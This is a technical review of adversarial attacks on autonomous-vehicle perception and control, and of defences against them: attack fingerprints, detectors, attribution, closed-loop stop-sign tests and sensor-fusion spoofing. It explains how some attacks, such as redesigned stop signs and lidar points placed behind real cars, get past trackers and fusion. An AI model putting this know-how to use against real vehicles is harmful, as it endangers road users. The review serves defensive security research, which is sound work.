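A steering unit can reject commands that are too large or that change too quickly. In the lane-keeping example from control theory, an attacker who added 0.15 metres to every correction displaced the vehicle by 0.3 metres. If the steering unit limits each correction to 0.1 metres, the vehicle is 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.275 metres off centre after each of the first four steps, and still ends up at 0.3. If the attacker replaces the command, the vehicle drifts another 0.1 metres at every step for as long as the attack lasts.

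Limits on actuator commands mainly give the driver or another safety system time to react. The steering limit in the road-patch study by Sato and colleagues kept the effect of a single frame tiny, but the simulated car left its lane within about a second. Tighter limits would give more time, but they could prevent the car from swerving to avoid an obstacle. The unit that receives the command also has to enforce the limits, because a check in the planner cannot stop a message that enters the network after it.

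#### Comparing command with motion

A controller can compare the steering angle it commanded with the angle a sensor measures, or with how the car turns. The alarm threshold has to allow for ordinary differences caused by side wind, worn parts and slippery roads. The attacker also has to be unable to alter the measurement, or they could falsify it to hide a false movement, as in the threat model of Nagaraja and colleagues.

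#### Separated networks and emergency stops

The Jeep had two buses, but the radio was connected to both, so the separation did not protect the steering. Complete separation is hardly possible in a car with lane keeping, because the camera system has to send commands to the steering. Designers can instead put a gateway between the networks that passes only the messages each side needs. This blocks steering commands from an entertainment system, but the gateway has to pass those from the driving computer, so it does not stop false commands if that computer is compromised.

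Feng and colleagues recommend that stopping functions keep working even when the main controller is compromised. A stop button that uses the same wireless link as the commands would not meet this recommendation. Stopping can also be dangerous. A ground robot can usually cut power to its motors and stand still, but a drone that does so falls.

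## An experiment that compared attack fingerprints on one small vehicle

A controller can detect interference with commands on their way to the motors by comparing the movement it ordered with the movement that followed, but this comparison reveals little about the kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a few more measurements would reveal more. They ran eight attacks on one small vehicle and recorded how far the steering strayed, how long the software took to process each frame, and how many frames it processed per second.

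They call this combination the attack's fingerprint, and suggest that a monitor could use it to recognise an attack and choose a response. This would class attacks by their symptoms in the running system instead of by place, target or timing. A vehicle can measure symptoms, but not an attack's insertion point, while it drives.

### The vehicle and the eight attacks

The experiment used two inexpensive research platforms, the JetRacer, which steers like a car, and the Yahboom X3, whose wheels let it move in any direction. The main results all come from the X3. It follows the road using only a camera, and a small image-recognition network picks a point on the road ahead. The point's horizontal position sets the steering, and its vertical position influences the speed.

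Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The researchers report ten runs for each attack. They compared processing time and frame rate under attack with their values in the first 5 seconds of the same run, and steering with the average from runs without an attack.

The assumed attacker in this experiment has already broken into the vehicle's software and knows the network completely. Six of the eight attacks enter at the model's input. FGSM and PGD perturb the pixels, two others add noise or substitute a synthetic picture of a road, and the last two delay or drop frames. The seventh alters the network's output before it reaches the controller. The eighth, called the phantom, projects false lane lines onto the road, so it needs no access to the software. None enters through the capture path, the model itself or the actuators.

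| Attack | Insertion point | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.018 | – | – |
| Altered output | Output channel | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| PGD | Model input | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Synthetic picture | Model input | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Phantom | Scene | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
| FGSM | Model input | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
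| Added noise | Model input | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Dropped frames | Model input | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Delayed frames | Model input | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

The negative values for the phantom mean that processing became slightly faster and the frame rate rose. Steering deviation is in the software's own units, which the paper does not convert to degrees or metres. The researchers also did not measure the vehicle's path or whether it left the lane. A deviation of 0.7 is a bigger steering error than one of 0.3, but it may not be more dangerous.

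### Three patterns and the proposed responses

Nguyen and colleagues draw three patterns from these results and propose a response to each.

| Pattern | Attacks | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Control-dominant: large steering deviation, normal timing | Altered output, phantom | Authenticate and limit commands (altered output); look for implausible road features and consult other sensors (phantom) |
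| Responsiveness-dominant: low frame rate, little steering deviation | Delayed frames, dropped frames | Give the control software priority and discard old frames |
| Mixed: steering, processing time and frame rate all affected | PGD | Abandon frames that miss their deadline, lower the image resolution, restart stalled perception software |

The paper describes FGSM separately as a moderate case and suggests light image filtering, a more robustly trained network and cautious driving in response. It is unclear where the two attacks that replace or corrupt the camera picture fit in the scheme.

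The researchers did not test the responses, because they left out all special defences to compare the attacks' effects directly. The vehicle's built-in limits still took effect occasionally, when the altered output was extreme. The researchers also didn't build a classifier and test whether it could identify the attack in runs it had not seen. Their claim that the fingerprints are separable is based on differences between averages.

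The attacks that dropped or delayed frames support the claim best. Both cut the frame rate by about three quarters but barely affected the steering, a combination that no other attack produced. The distinction is also useful because discarding old frames makes sense whatever caused the delay.

### Extra load from the attack code itself

FGSM and the phantom moved the steering by almost the same amount, 0.272 and 0.274. A monitor with these three measurements could tell them apart only by timing, since FGSM slowed processing by 23.8 per cent and the phantom did not slow it at all. (An overview earlier in the paper lists FGSM's frame rate as normal, which contradicts the measured drop of 21.1 per cent.)

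The timing differs because the attack code calculated each perturbation on the vehicle's own computer, between capture and inference, so the calculation counted as processing time. The network takes no longer to process a perturbed image than a normal one. An attacker who prepared a universal perturbation in advance would add almost no computation, and the fingerprint could look much like the phantom's.

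The same applies to PGD, whose repeated gradient calculations account for most of the 3,360 per cent increase and nearly doubled peak memory use. Without that load, PGD would probably move from the mixed pattern to the control-dominant one. Its published fingerprint describes PGD running on the victim's computer, so a monitor that looked for high load would miss the same perturbation if it were computed elsewhere.

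The load might also have caused part of PGD's steering error, because slow software steers using old frames. That part is probably small, since delaying or dropping frames lowered the frame rate even more than PGD did but changed the steering by less than 0.1.

The 6.5 per cent fall in processing time during the phantom attack probably reflects ordinary drift between the start of a run and the rest of it, because a projector beside the track can't make the vehicle's computer faster. If so, the increases of 2 to 9 per cent for altered output, added noise and synthetic pictures could also be partly drift. The researchers made runs without an attack that could have shown whether this is so, but they published only the steering figure for them.

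### One fingerprint, several insertion points

The synthetic picture moved the steering by 0.342 and left the timing nearly normal, which is again the control-dominant pattern. Attacks on the scene, the model input and the output channel therefore all produced this pattern, but they need largely different defences. Authenticating commands, for example, stops an attacker who alters the output but not one who projects false lines onto the road. A monitor that detects only the pattern can trigger a general precaution, such as slowing down, but it can't identify which part of the vehicle is unreliable.

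One defence the paper lists is to compare the command that reaches the controller with the network's original result. This would help distinguish an output that someone altered on the way, where the two differ, from a misled network, where they agree. But under the study's own assumptions, an attacker inside the software might falsify the record of that result, along with the processing times and frame rates, so a trustworthy monitor would probably have to run on separate hardware.

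How the steering changes over time might also distinguish some of the attacks. According to the paper, the steering oscillates under PGD and is steadily biased when the output is altered. But the published results contain only averages over each run, so a reader can't tell how reliable this difference is.

Steering deviation is also much easier to measure on the test track than on a road. Without an attack, steering deviated from its average by only 0.018, presumably because the track required almost constant steering. On a winding road, normal steering would vary much more, so a large deviation from the average would be weak evidence of an attack. A monitor would need to know the correct steering at each point on the road, perhaps from a map or another sensor, and a vehicle with that information could detect many attacks without a fingerprint.

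### Problems with the statistics

The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval with each average. For the phantom's steering deviation, an average of 0.274 and a standard deviation of 0.125 would give an interval of about 0.185 to 0.363 if there were ten runs. The printed interval is 0.226 to 0.322, which would fit about 28 runs. The interval for FGSM would fit about 20. The printed steering intervals for added noise, synthetic pictures, and delayed and dropped frames fit ten runs.

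Either the number of runs varied or some of the calculations are wrong. Another passage suggests that the number varied, because it reports that PGD failed to find an effective perturbation in 3.2 per cent of trials. A single failure in ten trials would be 10 per cent, so a rate of 3.2 per cent requires at least 31 trials.

The result for delayed frames has a more serious problem, because the paper marks it as significant at the strictest of its three levels even though the data are compatible with no average increase in processing time. The printed interval for the increase runs from −1,104 to 3,738 per cent, and recalculating it for ten runs gives about −102 to 2,736. Both include zero. The standard deviation (1,984) is larger than the average (1,317). Processing time can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so a minority of runs with very large increases must have produced most of the average.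 A monitor designed to detect a typical increase of 1,317 per cent would therefore rely on a pattern that may seldom occur.

Altered output also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 0.708 around an average of 0.723. The bias may have been steady within each run, but its size differed widely between runs. The average deviation is the largest of all, but the paper does not mark it as significant. That is plausible given so much variation and a correction for testing many attacks at once.

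Correct intervals would still not show whether a monitor could recognise an attack, because they describe the uncertainty of the average and a monitor has to judge a single drive. Going by the standard deviations, individual phantom runs typically fell between about 0.15 and 0.40 and FGSM runs between about 0.16 and 0.39, so their steering figures overlap almost completely. A real monitor would also have less than 8 seconds to decide, because the vehicle can travel up to 16 metres in that time.

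Thresholds learned on one vehicle may not fit another. PGD's computing overhead was 27 per cent lower on the X3 than on the JetRacer, which has a weaker processor. Dim light also changed the fingerprints, and normal steering varied so much above 3 metres a second that attacks were harder to distinguish.

### Trained detectors on small vehicles

Nine years earlier, in *Cloud-based cyber-physical intrusion detection for vehicles using Deep Learning*, Loukas, Vuong and colleagues (2017) tested a trained detector on new data, a step that is missing here. Their vehicle was a remote-controlled robot 40 centimetres long. The detector used eight measurements: incoming and outgoing network traffic, processor load, disk activity, wheel speed, vibration, power and electric current.

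Vibration was informative because of the robot's fail-safe. When the attackers flooded the network connection, the robot kept losing contact with its operator, and the fail-safe stopped it each time. The repeated stopping and starting shook the chassis. Because this part of the fingerprint came from the fail-safe, a robot with a different one would leave a different trace under the same attack.

The detector's average accuracy was 95.4 per cent for flooding, 83.2 per cent for false commands and 82.2 per cent for malware that delayed network traffic. But 79 per cent of the flooding data came from periods of attack, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have been right that often. For a type of malware that was not in the training data, accuracy fell to 66.9 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a constant alarm. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates separately. The detector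 decided only whether an attack was under way, so even this study did not test whether the traces reveal the type of attack.

A more recent detector targets one attack that enters through the camera. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a laser to blind a small car's depth camera and trained several classifiers on measurements of the car's behaviour. The best classifier detected 89.4 per cent of the attack samples, and 80.1 per cent of its alarms were correct. Given the numbers of attack and normal samples, it must have raised false alarms on about 22 per cent of the normal ones.

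The same study reports a much better result at a selected alarm threshold, with 3.98 per cent false alarms and no missed attacks. But the researchers appear to have chosen that threshold using the same data they reported results on. Samples from the same drives probably also ended up in both the training and test data, which makes a detector look better than it would be on a new drive.

Tsai and colleagues used a simpler method against software tampering. The car regularly calculated a short code (a hash) from its model and configuration files and compared it with a stored value. This caught every change they made, and the car then switched to a backup perception module and still stopped at a stop sign. A hash check identifies exactly which file was altered, which no behavioural fingerprint can do. However, it covers only the files on its list, so it would miss a blinded camera or code that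 alters pictures in memory.

### Monitors that name the attacked component

A monitor that uses a model of its vehicle's motion can sometimes locate a previously unseen attack. In 2017, Guo and colleagues built a robot monitor that tests several hypotheses in parallel, each assuming that certain sensors are reliable and the others may be under attack. For each hypothesis, it predicts the robot's position from the last command and checks the prediction against the sensors assumed reliable. The hypothesis that fits best indicates which sensors are under attack, and any remaining difference between commanded and actual movement indicates an attack on the wheels.

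The robot had a wheel counter, a lidar and an indoor positioning system. In 11 attack scenarios, the monitor correctly identified the affected components, even when two of the three sensors were wrong at the same time. The false-alarm rate was 0.86 per cent and the missed-attack rate was 0.97 per cent, under a strict test that counted an alarm as false if it named the wrong component.

The monitor identifies where an attack takes effect but not what caused it. Malware that altered the wheel commands and an object that jammed a wheel both appeared as an attack on the actuators. The monitor also needs at least one correct sensor and an accurate model of the robot's motion to work well. The robot carried no camera and moved at about 5 centimetres a second in an indoor area of 3 by 4 metres.

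Outdoor disturbances such as wind can trigger false alarms in such monitors. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) reports false alarms in 15 to 20 per cent of cases for three detectors that compare predictions with measurements. A false alarm matters more when the monitor also determines the vehicle's response, because the vehicle may then switch off a working sensor.

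### Watching several frames

A detector can also examine the pictures themselves and check several frames before raising an alarm. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, studied this with stickers on traffic signs. Their detector brightens each picture and checks whether the network's output changes considerably. The output for a clean sign usually stays the same, while the effect of stickers often depends on the exact brightness. The detector then takes a majority vote over the frames.

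The detector caught 80 per cent of the altered signs and raised false alarms on 19 per cent of the clean ones in the still pictures that the researchers used to set the threshold. They then filmed real signs while moving towards them from about 15 metres away. The table shows how often the detector judged a frame correctly with one of the networks they tested.

| Sign | Single frame | Last 10 frames | All frames so far |
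|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 87.4% | 88.6% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 85.4% | 87.4% | 98.6% |
| Clean yield sign | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Altered stop sign | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Altered speed-limit sign | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Altered yield sign | 86.3% | 89.8% | 83.3% |

With all the frames, false alarms on clean signs fell from between 7 and 15 per cent to between 0 and 7 per cent. Kaur and colleagues also proved that voting must help if the detector is right more than half the time, its errors are independent from frame to frame, and the number of frames n is large enough:

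n > 2 × [ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of single frames that the detector judges correctly. The formula requires at least 10 frames for p = 0.9 and 81 for p = 0.6. (The paper's own worked examples are half as large, apparently because they leave out the factor of 2.)

The errors in the videos were clearly not independent from frame to frame. Accuracy on the clean stop sign was 87.4 per cent for single frames. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten frames would have raised it above 99 per cent, but it rose only to 88.6 per cent. Successive frames look alike, so an error in one frame tends to recur in the next. With the altered yield sign, voting over the whole video made the result worse. The researchers did not test stickers designed to evade the detector.

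Such preparation defeated PercepGuard in the umbrella tests by Xie and colleagues. The share of prepared attacks it caught was below its 5 per cent false-alarm rate in earlier driving tests.

The benefit of several frames is smaller in *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a 3D object detection network. When the monitor was set to catch 80 per cent of the cases it should, the false-alarm rate was 50.2 per cent with several frames and 53.5 per cent with one. When it was set to catch 95 per cent, the rate rose to 75.9 per cent even with several frames, so a vehicle that slowed down at every alarm would hardly be usable.

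Some detectors appear to do much better because their tests are small. *A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering* (2025) reports that a detector for FGSM in vehicle video caught 109 of 122 altered pictures and raised no false alarms on 77 clean ones. With so few clean pictures, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent, or about one false alarm a second at 30 frames a second.

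### Tracing an altered picture to the method that made it

Researchers who study adversarial images instead use "fingerprint" to mean the pattern that an attack method leaves in the image. If software could recognise that pattern in the model's input, it could distinguish FGSM from a projected line even when both have the same effect on the steering.

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reported early evidence that a classifier can recover an attack's method, target network and settings. It remained unclear whether this also works when an attacker submits only a single picture. The classifier in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) also had to distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones. It recognised 86.4 per cent of clean pictures as clean and attributed the rest to some attack. It identified almost all of the strongest PGD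 perturbations but only 76.2 per cent of the weakest FGSM ones.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, tested how well a classifier could identify the attack used on a picture. They used five attack methods, four of them at four strengths, which made 17 classes. A classifier named the correct class in 99.4 per cent of cases when given the exact perturbation, and in 54.8 per cent when given only the attacked picture. A defender normally has only the picture, since isolating the perturbation exactly would require the original picture.

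The researchers therefore estimated the perturbation by compressing the attacked picture as a JPEG, which removes much of the fine detail, and subtracting the result from the attacked picture. The remainder contains most of the perturbation and some ordinary detail. The classifier identified the class correctly from this remainder in about 85 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 72 per cent when they added weaker versions of one attack, which were harder to trace.

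Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, report higher rates. On a large collection of photographs, their system identified the attack method correctly in 99.78 per cent of cases and the targeted network in 97.84 per cent. The rates stayed similar (99.81 and 96.41 per cent) when they mixed in clean pictures, as would happen if a detector passed on its false alarms. But the task was easier because it included only three methods and even the weakest FGSM and PGD perturbations exceeded the common limit of 8 out of 255. The strongest were many times larger.

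All four attribution studies classify still pictures rather than frames from a moving vehicle. Identifying the attack method does not identify the attacker, because anyone can download software for FGSM or PGD. Attribution also works only for attacks that leave a perturbation in the picture, which excludes altered commands and delayed frames. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test attackers who try to disguise their method, and they left methods missing from the training data for future work. A classifier that must choose among 17 known classes will assign one of them even to an attack it was not trained on.

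## Closed-loop studies of whether a perception error changes what the vehicle does

A car can miss a stop sign in most of its camera frames and still stop at the line. Researchers usually score a detector one frame at a time, but a vehicle acts on many frames, often uses several sensors, and follows a plan with some margin for error. The failures that matter on the road are system-level failures, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define as departures from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. Researchers need closed-loop tests to find out whether a wrong detection leads to one.

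### How later stages absorb or prolong an error

A tracker has rules for when to accept a new object and when to drop an old one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested several such rules in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Under one of them, the tracker accepts an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it after missing it in 40 consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, an attacker has to keep a stop sign undetected for 1.3 seconds before this tracker drops it, and a single correct detection restarts the count.

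The same persistence helps an attacker who wants to create a false object. Four false detections take little more than a tenth of a second, but the object could then stay in the tracker's memory for another 1.3 seconds, in which a car at 56 kilometres an hour travels 21 metres. If the tracker does drop a real object, it needs detections in four frames before it accepts the object again.

Motion prediction can increase the effect of a perception error. The software may detect a false car at a moderate distance and predict that it will soon move into the vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues describe how the planner may then brake hard, even though the false car is not near the vehicle.

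Planning margins determine which perception errors matter. A car travelling at 48 kilometres an hour that brakes firmly (at 6 metres per second squared) needs about 15 metres to stop. If its detector misses a stop sign at 40 metres but detects it at 25, the car can still stop in time. Misses in the last 15 metres also have little effect, because by then the car is already braking or can no longer stop in time.

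Vehicle dynamics slow the effect of a steering error, as the steering limit did in the road-patch study by Sato and colleagues. But a car that has drifted for a second also needs time to return to its path, and meanwhile its camera captures the lane from an unusual position, which may cause further errors.

### What a success rate per frame implies

Suppose an attack has to succeed in ten frames in a row. If the frames were independent, like throws of a die, an attack that succeeds in 70 per cent of frames would manage this about 3 per cent of the time:

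0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

If the chance of success is 90 per cent per frame, the chance of success on all ten frames is about 35 per cent. These figures apply to ten particular frames. Over one second, or 30 frames, the chance of at least ten successes in a row is about 19 per cent for the first attack and 87 per cent for the second.

Successive real frames look alike, so an error in one tends to recur in the next and the frames are not independent. One of the altered stop signs that Wang and colleagues tested went undetected in 41 per cent of frames on average, but the detector missed it in at least 96 per cent of frames beyond 30 metres and in almost none between 5 and 20 metres. Ten misses in a row were therefore close to certain at long range and close to impossible at short range, a difference the average does not show.

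### Altered stop signs and a car that stopped anyway

In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Shen, Wang and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that few researchers had tested whether an error in one component changes what the vehicle does. The team also ran a stop-sign attack in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

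Several of the same researchers worked on the 2023 study, which measured this gap for attacks others had published. Wang and colleagues printed full-size altered stop signs, filmed them from a road at 45 to 4 metres, and recorded how often each of four detectors found them. They then had a simulated car approach a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the rates they had measured. The rest of the car's software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

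The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 40, 48 and 56 kilometres an hour, with ten runs each. No attack made the car cross the stop line. In every case, the tracker still retained the sign when the car reached its braking distance.

Only one of the study's five combinations exceeded 70 per cent misdetection (71.2 per cent), and the average was about 45 per cent. Yet other researchers often cite the study for attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection but had no effect on the vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues cite it this way to explain why they tested on hardware.

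The 71.2 per cent success rate overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Calculated the same way, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Part of the gap between the component and system results therefore arose because the component score counted signs that were beyond the detector's range as successes for the attack.

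Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to account for the vehicle, concentrating on the critical range. This range runs from the farthest point where the detector can find a normal sign to the last point where the car can still stop. The table shows each result before and after the redesign. The last column covers up to three speeds.

| Detector | Missed at all distances | Missed in the critical range | Runs past the stop line |
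|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40–100% |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10–100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, while the overall rate of missed detections rose by only 17 to 21 points. Misses in the critical range explain most of the difference. This comparison excludes three of the nine combinations of detector and speed because the car also ran unaltered signs in those three. However, the paper's first set of results lists no violations without an attack at any speed.

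The original attacks were not always harmless, though. A further test at 56 kilometres an hour varied the tracker and the strength of the brakes. The car stopped every time with firm braking, but with gentler braking (3.4 metres per second squared) it ran the same altered sign in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker and 50 per cent with another. Gentler braking increased the stopping distance from 20 metres to 36. At 36 metres the detector missed the altered sign in every frame, but it also found a normal sign in only about a quarter of frames. The paper gives no results for a normal sign under gentle braking, so the weaker brakes alone may account for some of these failures.

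Attacks also succeeded more often against pedestrian detection than against stop-sign detection. An older attack that uses a patterned T-shirt led to a collision in 47 per cent of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82 per cent. The paper does not include runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unclear how much of the 47 per cent is due to the pattern.

Randomly deleting detections probably made the original attacks look somewhat weaker than they were, because it treated frames within each stretch of road as independent and so broke up the long runs of misses that make a tracker drop an object. Wang and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and did not test a real vehicle, so neither the zeros nor the 100 per cent figures predict what would happen on a road.

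### Later closed-loop tests

While Wang and colleagues studied a modular system, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in *AD²*, using the CARLA simulator. Their three simulated attacks disturbed only the camera images and required no access to the models. The table shows the driving score, out of 100, when the images were blurred as if sound had disturbed the camera's stabiliser.

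| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th, about two a second | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser could evidently make a serious mistake after fewer than ten bad frames in a row. Occasional blur affected Interfuser less, and Sahu and colleagues attribute this to a safety controller that restricts its commands. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that, even without an attack, it ran out of time and completed only 74 per cent of the route.

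The other two attacks gave much less regular results. Under the strongest simulated electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 100 with every 4th frame disturbed and 21.6 with every 11th. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. A single collision with another vehicle cuts the score by 40 per cent, so one chance collision could decide a result. The researchers used only one route of 1,130 metres, apparently with one run for each setting. The study is good evidence that brief disturbances can change how an end-to-end model drives, but it does not show how often this happens.

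Real cars also have safety functions that act after the driving model. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated OpenPilot with automatic emergency braking, limits on its commands and a driver who normally takes 2.5 seconds to react. They found that how well emergency braking works depends heavily on whether it has its own sensor. Suppose a car closes in on a slower one at 32 kilometres an hour, and an attack adds 15 metres to the distance the camera software reports. An emergency brake that relies on that figure reacts 1.7 seconds late, while one with its own radar reacts on time.

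False steering was harder to stop, although very alert drivers prevented notably more accidents. Safety functions could also interfere with each other. For example, the simulated driver holds the wheel still while braking for a collision warning, which does not help if the car is also leaving its lane. In these scenarios, the basic functions and the driver sometimes prevented more accidents than a defence based on machine learning.

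Chen and colleagues inserted the errors directly into the model's output, using error sizes from earlier patch studies. Their results therefore show what happens after a patch causes such an error, but not how often a patch would cause one.

### The system error propagation graph

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025 to trace sensor attacks in general, rather than simulating one attack on one car. They drew what they call a system error propagation graph, in which each node is an attack, an error in some component, or a physical impact such as a collision. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow can carry a condition that must hold before the error moves on.

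The nodes also have attributes. *Precision* is how closely the attacker controls the error, *continuity* is how reliably it lasts from frame to frame, and *intensity* is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. *Distance* is how far from the vehicle the error appears. Two more are whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time. Most values are low, medium or high. For example, an attack that succeeds in less than 90 per cent of frames can have at most medium continuity.

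In tracker hijacking, which Jia and colleagues introduced, a pattern in the camera's view makes the detector place a real object slightly to one side for a few frames, and the tracker then follows the false movement.

| Stage | Error | What it takes to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A pattern appears in the camera's view | The detector responds to it |
| Detection | The object's position shifts, with high precision and medium continuity | The vehicle relies on the camera alone, and the shift changes over time |
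| Tracking | The track follows the false position, now with high continuity | The false track lasts |
| Prediction | The software expects the object to move somewhere it will not | The predicted path affects the vehicle's own |
| Planning | The vehicle brakes for no reason, or fails to brake | The vehicle is moving and the error is close to it |
| Impact | Hard braking or a collision | – |

Continuity rises from medium to high between detection and tracking. This step is important because the attacker has to fool the detector for only a few frames, and the tracker then keeps the error going. The condition in the row above is just as important, because a lidar that measured the object's true position could stop the attack before it reached the tracker.

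Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen other researchers each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90 per cent of them rated it correct or largely correct on each aspect. Only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. This criticism is fair, because a path in the graph shows that an attack could reach the wheels but not how likely that is.

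The attributes can also be hard to interpret. The graph labels laser attacks on traffic lights as having high continuity, but Yan and colleagues' success rates stayed below the 90 per cent limit, even with the most vulnerable camera they tested. The label makes sense only if it describes the continuity the attack needs, rather than what the researchers achieved.

#### What makes attacks hard to carry through

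Judging from the graphs, an error usually has to appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a collision, but close errors are the hardest to produce. A nearby object fills more of the picture and shows more detail, which makes it harder to disguise. The stop-sign results fit this, since the detectors missed altered signs mostly at long range.

Attackers also struggle to keep an error precise and steady. In one study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, sustaining a false prediction over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

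Many perception errors matter only in certain traffic situations. Misreading a stop sign is dangerous if another car is crossing, and slow detection is dangerous if something ahead is braking. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a patch clearly weakened object detection when the car was passing oncoming traffic but had little effect when it turned right, and camouflage showed the opposite pattern.

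Researchers can also overestimate an attack by testing it on a simplified system. Some connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a complete vehicle. Apollo, a full driving system, smooths each object's path before predicting it and may not predict slow objects at all. One published attack makes a parked car appear to move slightly, and Apollo might never pass that movement to its predictor.

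Errors in the vehicle's own estimated position spread more widely than most, because detection, prediction and planning all use that position. Zhang and colleagues also list 12 attack paths that they think earlier researchers overlooked. They tested three of these paths on recorded driving data, which cannot show how a vehicle would respond. The graph does not cover end-to-end driving models.

### Sensor fusion as a defence and as a target

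Many researchers recommend sensor fusion against attacks on a single sensor, and the best evidence for it comes from attacks on lidar. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) inserted false lidar points into recorded road scenes to simulate cars that were not there. When they placed the points without regard to the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three widely used fusion algorithms. The software rejected the false cars because the image showed no car in the same place. A fourth algorithm did worse, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

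The researchers then placed the false points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so its image of the real car was also consistent with the false points. All eight algorithms they tested were vulnerable, including the five that combined camera and lidar. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, three specialised defences against false lidar data also failed to detect the attack.

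For almost every car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one variant of the attack produced a false object. This is a best case for the attacker, because on a road they would have to choose a variant without knowing which one works. Hallyburton and colleagues produced the false points with real equipment, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target moving. In a simulator, an attack sustained over many frames also misled Apollo's tracking and control.

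The camera worked correctly throughout, and its accurate picture made the false lidar data more believable. Fusion can expose a false value only if another sensor measures the same thing. A second distance sensor, for example, could expose the false cars. Lidar can check a camera's estimate of where an object is, but it cannot read a speed limit or the colour of a traffic light. For those, a map or a message from the traffic light would help more.

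Correct data from another sensor does not help if the model gives it too little weight. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, heavy blur in the camera images ruined the driving of Transfuser and Interfuser, even though both models also received intact lidar data. By contrast, lidar seemed to give some protection against the camera malware that Jha and colleagues studied.

Researchers have not tested most published attacks against sensor fusion, so it is unclear whether fusion would stop them. Zhang and colleagues found such tests for only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation. Khan and colleagues found that only 7 of the 48 studies they reviewed examined attacks on fusion, and that researchers often recommended fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they described. They attribute this partly to an assumption that redundancy is secure in itself. An untested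 camera attack may well fail against a car with lidar, but it could also succeed if the fusion software gives more weight to the camera.

### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation lets researchers repeat the same approach to the same stop sign while changing only one thing, such as the braking strength. If the outcome changes, they have good evidence that the change caused it. They can also let the car crash, whereas on a public road a test like that of Wang and colleagues would have meant driving through junctions without stopping.

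The simulator's images are a weak point. Wang and colleagues avoided relying on them by filming printed signs and transferring only the detection rates to the simulator. Khan and colleagues note that common simulators were built to develop driving software and do not readily reproduce how a laser beam weakens in humid air or overloads a sensor. Researchers therefore often insert the expected result of such an attack into the simulation, which then cannot test whether the attack would produce it.

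Timing can also be unrealistic. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, the simulator waited for the driving model to respond before it moved the traffic on. This makes runs easier to repeat, but the traffic would have stayed still even if the model took a full second to process a frame. An attack that causes delay would look harmless in such a test unless the researchers added the delay themselves.

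Simulated software may also lack parts of the real system. OpenPilot's commands are checked by a separate device connected to the car. The simulator does not include this device, so Chen and colleagues had to rebuild its checks, which they could do because OpenPilot's code is public. Most manufacturers keep their fusion rules, tracker settings and braking thresholds private. These settings can affect the results: in the stop-sign tests, changing only the braking strength raised violations from zero to 50 per cent. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend combining simulation with real vehicles. For closed commercial software, researchers have to test the production car itself.

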